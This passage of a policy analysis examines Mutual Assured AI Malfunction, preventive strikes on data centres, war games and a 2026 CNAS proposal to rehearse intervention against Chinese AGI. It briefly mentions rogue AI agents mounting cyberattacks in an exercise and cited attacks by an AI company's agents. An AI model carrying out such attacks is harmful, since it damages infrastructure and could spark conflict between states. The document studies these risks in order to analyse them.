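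But a short delay could matter more in AI. The 2025 strikes set Iran back by about six months, which only postponed the danger Israel feared. Setting the United States back by a similar amount could eliminate its lead in models, unless it did the same to China in return.

Civilian use has given nuclear facilities little protection. Osirak was attacked even though it was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, while no treaty specifically restricts attacks on data centres. But far more people depend on AI and cloud companies than depended on Osirak. An attack on these companies would harm banks, hospitals and businesses in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own, and would be harder to present as a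 strike on a weapons programme.

The cases differ most in how the target could respond. Syria did not retaliate in 2007. Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2026 but still disrupted a large part of the world's oil supply. The United States and China could each destroy the other's cities. The Soviet Union did not attack China's nuclear programme in 1969, even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads and China had a few dozen.

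## Can the threat of sabotage stop a bid for dominance?

An attack can be too dangerous to carry out and still be useful as a threat. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the threat, because governments would not start a bid for dominance if they expected rivals to sabotage it.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025 as both a description and a policy. IAPS separates the two more sharply than they did. As a description, MAIM means that states can already spy on and cripple each other's AI projects, and will do so if a rival approaches superintelligence alone. As a policy, it means that governments should keep their projects open to disruption and agree on rules, so that no state has to carry out the threat of sabotage.

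The description depends on AI development being vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories also have lax security. Fixing these weaknesses would take a country a lot of time and effort and make it less competitive.

The threatened response would increase in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was doing. It could then disrupt the project covertly, move to open cyberattacks, and physically strike data centres. It could go further and attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

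In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Hendrycks as saying that the main activity to deter is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects that a recursion would take months and that rivals could detect and sabotage it.

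Several measures would make the arrangement less dangerous. States would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would discuss in advance which projects would trigger a response and how that response would escalate. Inspections would help each side tell a recursion from an ordinary chatbot service without relying on spies alone. States would avoid protecting their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

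### Disruption instead of retaliation

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, the state making the threat has to strike first, because it is threatening to disrupt a rival's AI development before the capability exists.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. The strike breaks even when

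V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The same formula can describe a bid for AI dominance. If sabotage stops the bid, the state loses its investment but not its cities, so D is close to zero. The table shows how large the prize must be to justify each gamble if the state spends 1 on the attempt and would lose 100 to nuclear retaliation.

| Chance of success | Nuclear first strike | Bid for AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
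| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

Even if sabotage had a 90% chance of stopping a bid, the bid would make sense if the prize were worth more than ten times the cost of the bid. A rival could increase what the state stands to lose by threatening other things it values, but deterrence would then depend on the rival's willingness to start a wider war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate the loser in every domain, and therefore concludes that the race has no equivalent of a second strike. The assumption is doubtful if the loser has a large nuclear arsenal, which it could still use after losing the race.

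In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, including that an attack would be unmistakable, the attacker would be known and retaliation would be nearly certain. They find most of these features missing or doubtful in MAIM. RAND's Michael Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

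Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, although it more closely resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM would need to hold only for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify, while nuclear deterrence has had to work for generations. They are right that a threat to disrupt does not need a second strike. But they wrote in September 2025, five months before the campaign against Iran grew from limited strikes into a war, and Iran could not destroy American cities.

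### Is there a line that rivals could see?

A better test is whether MAIM meets the general requirements of deterrence, of which the nuclear kind is only one example. Abecassis sets out seven:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can monitor the red line.
3. The rival can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival is credibly able to carry out its threat.
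5. The rival is credibly willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state could gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

A red line at recursion can prevent dominance only if a state cannot become dominant without one. Recursion may be the most plausible route, but a state might also gain a large lead with AI that speeds up human researchers without replacing them. Abecassis adds that AI progress is general, so a model built for programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can also extend a finished model's abilities in ways they did not foresee. A state could therefore come very close to a recursion without doing anything that looked unusual. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps rather than a sudden leap. In that case, no single red line would contain the danger, but rivals would also have less reason to attack.

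Monitoring is a bigger problem. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons. Chips and data centres are easy to count but may be a poor measure of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much, which is why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. And spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so monitoring could cause a crisis.

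Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms if recursions were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun one, and that the agency detects 90% of real recursions but also raises the alarm in 10% of harmless cases. An alarm would be correct only about 32% of the time. Missing a real recursion could do as much harm as a false alarm. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack on mere suspicion.

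Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself, which would frighten states with or without MAIM. They add that inspections under MAIM would help. This answers only part of the objection, because even if states would misjudge one another anyway, MAIM makes sabotage the expected response to a judgement that is often wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that states can demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when its threat applied. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this objection by arguing that fear of an uncontrolled race would give both sides a reason to accept inspections. That is plausible, but it relies more on a shared interest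 in avoiding war than on the threat of sabotage.

Abecassis would move the red line to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centres. States would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, because the line would forbid harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

A red line also has to mean the same thing to both sides. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. AI's share of the research at Anthropic, for example, rose steeply during 2026, and it is hard to say at what percentage a rival should have objected.

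Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to take down its power grid. IAPS makes the same point about Russian pilots, who would probably take more risks near NATO countries if NATO had promised never to shoot at them. These examples show that a red line can be vague. But everyone can tell when a power grid has failed or an aircraft has crossed a border, whereas two governments could disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

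### Would a recursion leave time to respond?

Abecassis reports that some people expect a recursion to move too quickly for rivals to identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. IAPS points out that MAIM works only if the recursion moves at a middle speed. If it is too fast, it will take China by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage.

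A rival starts to respond only when it becomes suspicious. Suppose that it then needs six months to confirm its suspicion, decide what to do and escalate step by step. In Chan and colleagues' central case for software progress, if the rival became suspicious on the first day, the leader's software would be about 2.6 times as efficient by the time the response was complete. If the rival became suspicious after ten months, the leader's software would improve about 19-fold during the response, and about 130-fold from the first day.

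A 130-fold gain is still well short of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so on these figures even a slow rival would probably have time to respond. But if everything happened ten times as fast, progress would speed up tenfold in about seven weeks instead of 17 months, and the response would come far too late.

Speed also affects how violent the response would be. The escalation ladder is safer than a sudden attack because each step leaves time for talks. A rival with only weeks to act would have to skip the early steps or start escalating before it had good evidence. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. If both sides believed this, the leader would have a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to act early.

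Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore holds under the central estimates, provided that the rival notices the recursion early. If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, they would use inspections to enforce earlier red lines. That is sensible, but states would have to agree to the inspections before knowing whether they needed them.

### Could a state carry out its threat?

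A threat of sabotage is credible only if the rival has the means to disrupt the project. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could guarantee a project's failure. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference, and they can restore a copy saved before it began. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both countries but stopped neither.

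Physical attacks face a similar limit. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres or train its models elsewhere. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even a very large loss of AI compute might delay a country only briefly. Under the earlier assumptions about new chips, a country that lost half of its compute would regain its previous level in about four months, and one that lost 90% would do so in about six and a half. A year after the larger attack, the country would be about three months behind where it would have been without it. To hold the country back for years, the attacker would have to keep attacking or cut off the supply of chips, and either would amount to war.

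MAIM may not need to stop a project permanently. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the proposal argues that the gap between states is what matters, so even stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows that gap. IAPS suggests that China might not need to damage anything if it could make the United States worry that its models had been tampered with, because the US military would then hesitate to use them.

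The critics are right that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it, but while the American lead in models is short, a delay may be enough for China.

The rival must also seem willing to act, and the leader can try to deter it with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. China has also issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, as IAPS notes, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

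Wildeford and Delaney also question whether governments would see the danger in time. Training an AI model is a normal business activity today, while firing missiles at a data centre is almost unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. They expect attitudes to physical attacks to change as well, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

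Their answer is convincing for espionage and covert disruption, which officials can approve without believing in superintelligence. It is much weaker for open attacks, because a president or general secretary would have to be nearly certain of the danger before ordering one. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

### Would the escalation stay under control?

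In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr predicted that each side would study the other's AI development with near paranoia. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in the words Mazarr quotes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed steps would reduce it.

Agreed steps would help only if both sides understood them in the same way, and covert sabotage makes this difficult. It is less provocative than a missile attack, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. The victim could then be overconfident, and both sides could expect to win.

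Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim of an AI-assisted attack may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage discourages a bid whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. They are right about the risk of damage, but they also say that early attacks can warn a state that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack would be a poor warning because the United States could not tell whose line it had crossed. It might also retaliate against China for something Russia had done.

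The attacker might not be a state. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was one of the main things they needed to do to shape an international response. The scenario is no longer far-fetched after the attacks by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited. If such agents accidentally damaged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could reasonably suspect deliberate sabotage.

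### What would a deterred state lose?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that the threat might be too weak to change a rival's mind. If a state halts its AI programme to avoid an attack, it loses the programme, which is about as much as it would lose in the attack. It might as well continue, since the attack could fail or never come.

The strength of this argument depends on what the red line forbids. Suppose ordinary AI is worth 30 to a state and a successful bid for dominance is worth 100. If the red line forbids only a recursion, the state can obey it and keep the 30. If the state bids and is sabotaged, it gets nothing, so bidding is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. If the red line forbade all advanced AI, an obedient state would keep nothing, and any chance of success would justify the bid.

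Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky activities such as a recursion, which gives the state something to protect. But they also want to avoid damage to harmless data centres. If sabotage destroyed only the recursion, a state whose bid failed would still have its ordinary AI, worth 30, and would lose only the cost of trying. A threat precise enough to spare harmless data centres may therefore be too weak to deter a bid.

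A larger prize makes deterrence even harder. If dominance were worth 1,000 instead of 100, sabotage that destroyed everything would have to work more than 97% of the time to deter a bid. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would be much more likely to get out of control than a threat simply to make the project fail.

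Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM is useful even if a state presses ahead, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is probably true, but it shows only that MAIM could slow a bid for dominance, while the full name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, implies that it would stop one.

Abecassis's last condition is that the deterred state weighs costs and benefits. It doesn't have to be perfectly rational, and caution could help deterrence. A government might refuse to gamble a huge investment on a project that a rival would probably sabotage, even if the average payoff looked attractive. But fear could make leaders take risks that they would normally avoid. IAPS expects the United States would rather negotiate than risk a world war, but recognises that its politicians might see a deal as weakness.

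Several private companies also shape American AI policy. Their executives could start a recursion before the president had considered China's threat, and a government afraid of losing its lead might not stop them. China would have to deter the companies as well as Washington.

### Would protecting data centres provoke an attack?

A state can protect its AI projects by hardening its data centres against attack or spreading the work over many sites. Mazarr considers this stabilising, since a rival gains little by attacking something it cannot destroy. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the American AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that hardening could be destabilising. In their view, a state that hardens its projects while refusing inspections confirms that it is bidding for dominance, and its rivals could then justifiably consider stronger measures.

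The earlier condition for a worthwhile attack, a(1 − p)L > K, helps explain the disagreement. Suppose again that L, the harm from falling permanently behind, is 100 and K, the cost of attacking, is 40. Protection lowers a, the chance that an attack works. But it also makes theft harder, which lowers p, the chance of keeping up.

| Situation | Chance that an attack works | Chance of keeping up by waiting | Expected gain from attacking | Result |
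|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection planned | 70% | 50% | 35 | Wait |
| Protection under construction | 70% | 20% | 56 | Attack |
| Protection complete | 30% | 20% | 24 | Wait |

Mazarr's argument applies once the leader's defences are finished, and Hendrycks and Khoja's applies while they are being built. During that time, the trailing nation can still attack successfully, but it expects to lose both that ability and its access to the leader's secrets. The leader could make this period safer by letting the trailing nation keep up in some other way. If the trailing nation's chance of keeping up stayed at 50%, its gain from attacking would remain at 35 and it would wait.

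It also matters whether the protection hides the data centre. Thicker walls and spare power supplies make a data centre harder to disable but leave it just as visible. Secret or scattered sites are also harder to disable, but they make it harder for a rival to judge how far the leader has come. Nuclear submarines are hidden too, but they hide the ability to retaliate, which reassures a government that fears attack and threatens only those who start a war. A hidden data centre could conceal the project that rivals fear.

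IAPS lists a policy that would suit supporters of MAIM, which is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what laboratories are doing. But criminals and other states could use the same weaknesses. Wildeford and Delaney describe the reverse approach, in which the United States would protect and conceal its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Their approach would leave China in the most dangerous row of the table throughout construction.

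Visible protection combined with inspections is probably the safest choice, because it would reduce the damage from an attack without making a rival much more uncertain.

### What has changed since 2025

At Emberson's estimated growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute increased about eightfold in the 21 months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal. An attacker would now have to destroy much more hardware to remove the same share of the total.

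Training has become more efficient as well. If algorithms improve about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, developers at the end of 2026 can reach a given level of capability with about one twenty-third of the compute they needed in March 2025. A training run that required 100,000 chips then would need about 4,300 of the same chips now. The largest projects still use enormous data centres, but a country could reach the previous year's frontier at a much smaller and less conspicuous site.

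This weakens Abecassis's alternative, a red line based on compute. If the limit stayed the same, developers could build ever more capable models without crossing it. Governments would have to lower it repeatedly, and each reduction would put more harmless data centres over the limit.

The balance between cyberattack and defence is harder to judge. Open-weight models have spread powerful hacking abilities, so any state that can run them can threaten covert disruption more credibly. But a leader that is months ahead can use its best model to find and repair flaws before its rival has an equally good one to exploit them.

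If AI began to improve itself recursively, that advantage would grow, so cyberattacks might be least effective when a rival most needed them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. Iran's attacks in the Gulf have since shown that physical strikes can put large data centres out of action for months, though the targets were not in a nuclear power. Covert methods may therefore become less reliable, while the method most like an act of war has been shown to work against non-nuclear states.

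## How likely is an attack over AI?

A government that cannot deter a rival's bid for AI dominance has to decide whether stopping it is worth a war. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether the race for AGI could tempt states to use force to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to a rival. Even assuming that rapid AI progress continues, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

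Four variables determine the pressure to attack in their framework, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect,
2. how well different ways of preventing it would work,
3. what each of these would cost,
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The first three resemble terms in the earlier condition for a worthwhile attack: the harm from falling behind, the chance of success and the cost. The belief that conflict is inevitable lowers the effective cost of attacking. Suppose a war would cost a state 40 whenever it came. If the state expects no war otherwise, attacking costs it the full 40. If it thinks there is an 80% chance of war later anyway, waiting has an expected cost of 32, so attacking now adds only 8.

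Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if leaders also expect that the change will be rapid and that the first state to get AGI will stay ahead.

### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

The final version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios for preventive military action and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is surprising, because a trailing nation seems to have more to fear. MAIM, for example, is mainly about attacks by trailing nations.

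The leader's position helps explain the finding. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a trailing government has to guess from intelligence reports and company announcements. The leader could use AGI to plan an attack and to defend itself against retaliation. It would also be attacking a weaker rival.

Let s be the probability a government assigns to AGI being decisive, L its loss if it did nothing, and a the probability that an attack would work. The expected gain from attacking is then s × a × L. The figures below are invented to show how the leader could be more likely to attack even with less at stake.

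| | Trailing nation, before the leader has AGI | Leader with AGI, before its rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AGI is decisive | 30% | 90% |
| Loss if it does nothing | 100 | 60 |
| Chance that an attack works | 40% | 70% |
| Expected gain from attacking | 12 | 38 |
| Cost of attacking | 40 | 20 |
| Result | Wait | Attack |

The leader attacks here only because AGI has halved the cost. If its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons and the cost stayed at 40, the leader would wait too. Disarming a large nuclear power that had time to respond would probably be hard, even with AI, so neither China nor the United States is likely to attack the other. A smaller state close to AGI but without nuclear weapons would be in more danger.

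A leader also has safer ways to protect a monopoly than attacking a rival. It can restrict chip exports, guard its models or use AGI to move further ahead. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 rather than fight to keep it.

### What happens in war games

Nobody has fought a war over AGI, so researchers have used games to explore how one might start. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. There are typically four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Some represent governments such as the United States and China, others represent developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, and all are trying to build "radically transformative AI".

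In the games, players often split into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. When players used force before the final stage of a game, they mostly did so over Taiwan. Spying was widespread, and stealing model weights or algorithms was one of the most common moves. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so no single winner emerged. By 2024 the three lead facilitators had become much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

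In these games the loser attacks, whereas Burdette and Demelash think the leader is more likely to attack. The games' design may explain much of the difference. It assumes that transformative AI is possible, so a losing team cannot dismiss the danger as science fiction. Players also have little reason to fear retaliation that would come after the game ends.

It is also unclear how often the attacks happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on a structured interview with the three facilitators, not on a count of moves. They write that races "often" end this way, while Axios reports that governments falling behind "sometimes" resort to force.

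RAND tested American reactions in Two Moonshots, an exercise it ran six times. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the president, in discussions led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asked for government support, saying it had reached AGI.

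Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. RAND's main findings mention capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to classified data for AI companies, but not a military strike.

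Two Moonshots supports the RAND study's emphasis on beliefs, because participants with the same information wanted different things depending on what they thought AGI would do. It doesn't indicate how Beijing would react, since all the participants were advising an American president.

Games like these can reveal a motive or a misunderstanding that planners had not considered, but they are poor evidence of how likely a war is. Even if none of six games had ended in an attack, the true rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. After 43 games without an attack, it could still be about 7%. Those rates would also be for players who risk nothing, in crises that the designers deliberately made severe.

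### What do Beijing and Washington believe?

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 CNAS report uses four ways of interpreting Chinese policy to judge how far China is pursuing AGI. It concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

In public, China stresses cooperation. Its 2025 global action plan called for countries to work together on developing and regulating AI. According to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese news portal 中华网, China has always held that military AI must stay under human control and that technology should not become a weapon or divide countries into blocs. Mazarr found that most reports suggest Chinese scholars do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage.

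These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect, because a government that was secretly racing would probably say much the same. Some Americans discount them completely. The think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and that rules proposed by Beijing would mostly hurt the United States.

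Beijing's reluctance to buy the advanced chips that Washington recently allowed is stronger evidence that China's government does not expect AGI to decide the contest within a year or two. If it did, it would probably have bought every chip it could get.

American leaders talk more as if they are in a race. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues note that he has also said the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so". They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who in August 2026 called for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

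But the Trump administration's actions have been less consistent. It approved licences for hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for China, which it would be very unlikely to do if it expected Chinese AGI to be ruinous. Trump and Xi also discussed AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the CNAS report. The US has since tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. On this evidence, neither government yet holds the full set of beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

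Beliefs about a rival's strength can change faster than its data centres or armies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. A single demonstration might create that belief, whether or not it was correct.

Import AI points out that this leaves people who advise governments with a dilemma. If they persuade leaders that AI will transform the world, they may also make an attack more likely. But Rendall and colleagues note that complacency, while it may make preventive war less likely, may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Advisers could reduce the problem by explaining that an attack would probably fail, as well as why AI is dangerous.

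### The proposal to rehearse an intervention

The August 2026 CNAS report shows how a country that is ahead in AI might come to consider an attack. One of its nine recommendations is an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The others include discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

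Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, went further at an online event on 3 September (the date given in a Taiwanese report, 三立新聞網's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取*, 2026). According to 中华网, which relied on the South China Morning Post, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening, with options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons, starting with the science and then working out its consequences for policy.

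Some headlines turned this into a call for war. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed that instruction to Stokes. The German site WinFuture, in *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026), said he wanted the United States to bomb the data centres. The headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was closer to what Stokes had said.

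The report recommends rehearsing a decision, not bombing anything. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as writing that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The report imagines a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether that will happen, so Wilkins is wrong to write that it assumes AGI is inevitable.

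Wilkins quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and takes the laggard to be the United States. But the report covers the possibility of either country getting AGI first, so China would have the same options if it were behind. Stokes adds that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If governments share that view, covert sabotage is much more likely than an open attack, though each side could misjudge what the other would tolerate.

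Critics still had grounds to object, because asking agencies what intelligence would justify a strike is a step towards being able to order one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned that bombing Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack the centres over how China might use them in future.

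中华网 put Hartung's phrase in its headline. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that openly discussing such strikes damages relations. Chinese officials who read the coverage could decide to hide or harden their data centres. That would leave Washington less certain about Chinese progress, and so more worried.

The proposal also suggests that the leading nation might attack out of fear of being overtaken, although attacks driven by fear are usually expected from the trailing nation. The United States leads in models by only a few months, and Stokes's report raises the possibility of sudden Chinese breakthroughs in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. If the United States attacked to stop them, it would be trying to prevent a Chinese monopoly on AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider such an attack less likely than one meant to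 preserve an existing monopoly.

Rehearsing an attack could make one more or less likely. Officials would have a plan ready in a crisis, but they might also learn how little a strike would achieve, as American officials did in the 1960s when planning against China's nuclear programme.

### Reasons for doubt, and the exceptions

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give three reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over AI. Policymakers may not take superintelligence seriously while it remains theoretical. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And because both leading countries have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless.

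The last reason is the most persuasive for now. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy could show the world photographs of Soviet missile sites. A photograph of a data centre would not show whether the computers inside were running a chatbot or something more dangerous, so an American or Chinese leader who ordered an attack would be risking millions of lives on an interpretation.

That protection would weaken if the danger became visible. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's best AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But by the time a government saw clear evidence, it might be too late to act. The most dangerous case is an explosion that rivals can recognise early and that moves slowly enough for an attack to make a difference.

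Suppose there is a 20% chance that, within ten years, either government comes to see a rival's AGI as both imminent and decisive, and a 10% chance that it then attacks openly. The overall probability of an open attack is 2%. If AI were visibly improving itself, and this raised those figures to 60% and 25%, the probability would be 15%. All four inputs are guesses, but they illustrate how the risk can be low on average but high in a crisis.

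AI could also make peace easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help states monitor arms-control agreements and make binding commitments. Either would help address the causes of preventive war if both sides trusted the AGI.

### The link to Taiwan

AI could contribute to a war without being its main cause. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Leaders in such a crisis might have to decide quickly while AI systems flooded them with information, some of it planted by other countries or groups.

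China might even see a conflict over Taiwan as a way to slow American AI without attacking the United States itself, but the benefit would come slowly. If a war stopped American compute from growing at all while China's own factories doubled its compute every year, China would need about 2.8 years (ln 7 / ln 2) to catch up from one-seventh as much. Annual doubling is a generous assumption, because a war would also disrupt Chinese chipmaking. Similarly, players in Intelligence Rising who interrupted the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

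Seizing or blockading Taiwan would be a poor response to an intelligence recursion that might be over in months. Either would make more sense as part of a long competition over chips, and only for a government that already wanted Taiwan for other reasons.

Even a small effect on the chance of such a war would matter. If there were a 10% chance of war over Taiwan in the next ten years, and rivalry over AI raised it by a fifth, to 12%, the added two percentage points would equal the risk of a direct attack in the earlier calculation. Once a war had begun, data centres would also be likely targets, as they were in the Gulf.

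### Signs to watch

Some developments would justify raising or lowering the estimate. The CNAS report recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Tracking these would help it judge how close a rival was to AGI, but not how either government would react. The signs below cover both questions.

| What to watch | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
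| Leaders' beliefs | Officials describe AGI as imminent and its advantages as permanent | Officials treat AI mainly as a tool for growth and public services |
| Pace of progress | AI research needs fewer people each month, and the gap between the countries widens | Followers keep matching new models within a few months |
| Preparations | Armed forces or spy agencies plan for strikes on AI projects | Exercises lead officials to reject a strike |
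| Openness | Governments take over laboratories and conceal their work | Inspectors or foreign experts can check what large projects are doing |
| Diplomacy | The channel that Trump and Xi ordered never meets or breaks down | The two governments use it to discuss AGI |
| Taiwan | China blockades the island or the chip supply becomes a bargaining threat | Military activity around the island declines |

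No single sign would prove that an attack is coming. A government might hide a laboratory to prevent theft, for example, and armed forces routinely plan for wars that nobody intends to fight. Several signs together would be more alarming, particularly if leaders began to describe AGI as decisive while the gap between leading and trailing nations widened and talks failed.

Costly actions are better evidence of what leaders believe than speeches. If Beijing suddenly bought every foreign chip it could, or Washington cancelled profitable chip sales and moved its best laboratories to guarded sites, that would suggest leaders had started to believe what they now mostly say. Such signs might come late, because AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, as the CNAS report warns. A government could become convinced within days, after a secret intelligence briefing that outsiders would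 learn about only later.

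## Can a leading nation reassure its rivals?

A trailing government that saw a rival's AI as decisive might attack even if the rival had no hostile plans. The leading nation therefore has reason to show that it has none. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this through restraint, a strategy of showing rivals that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival.

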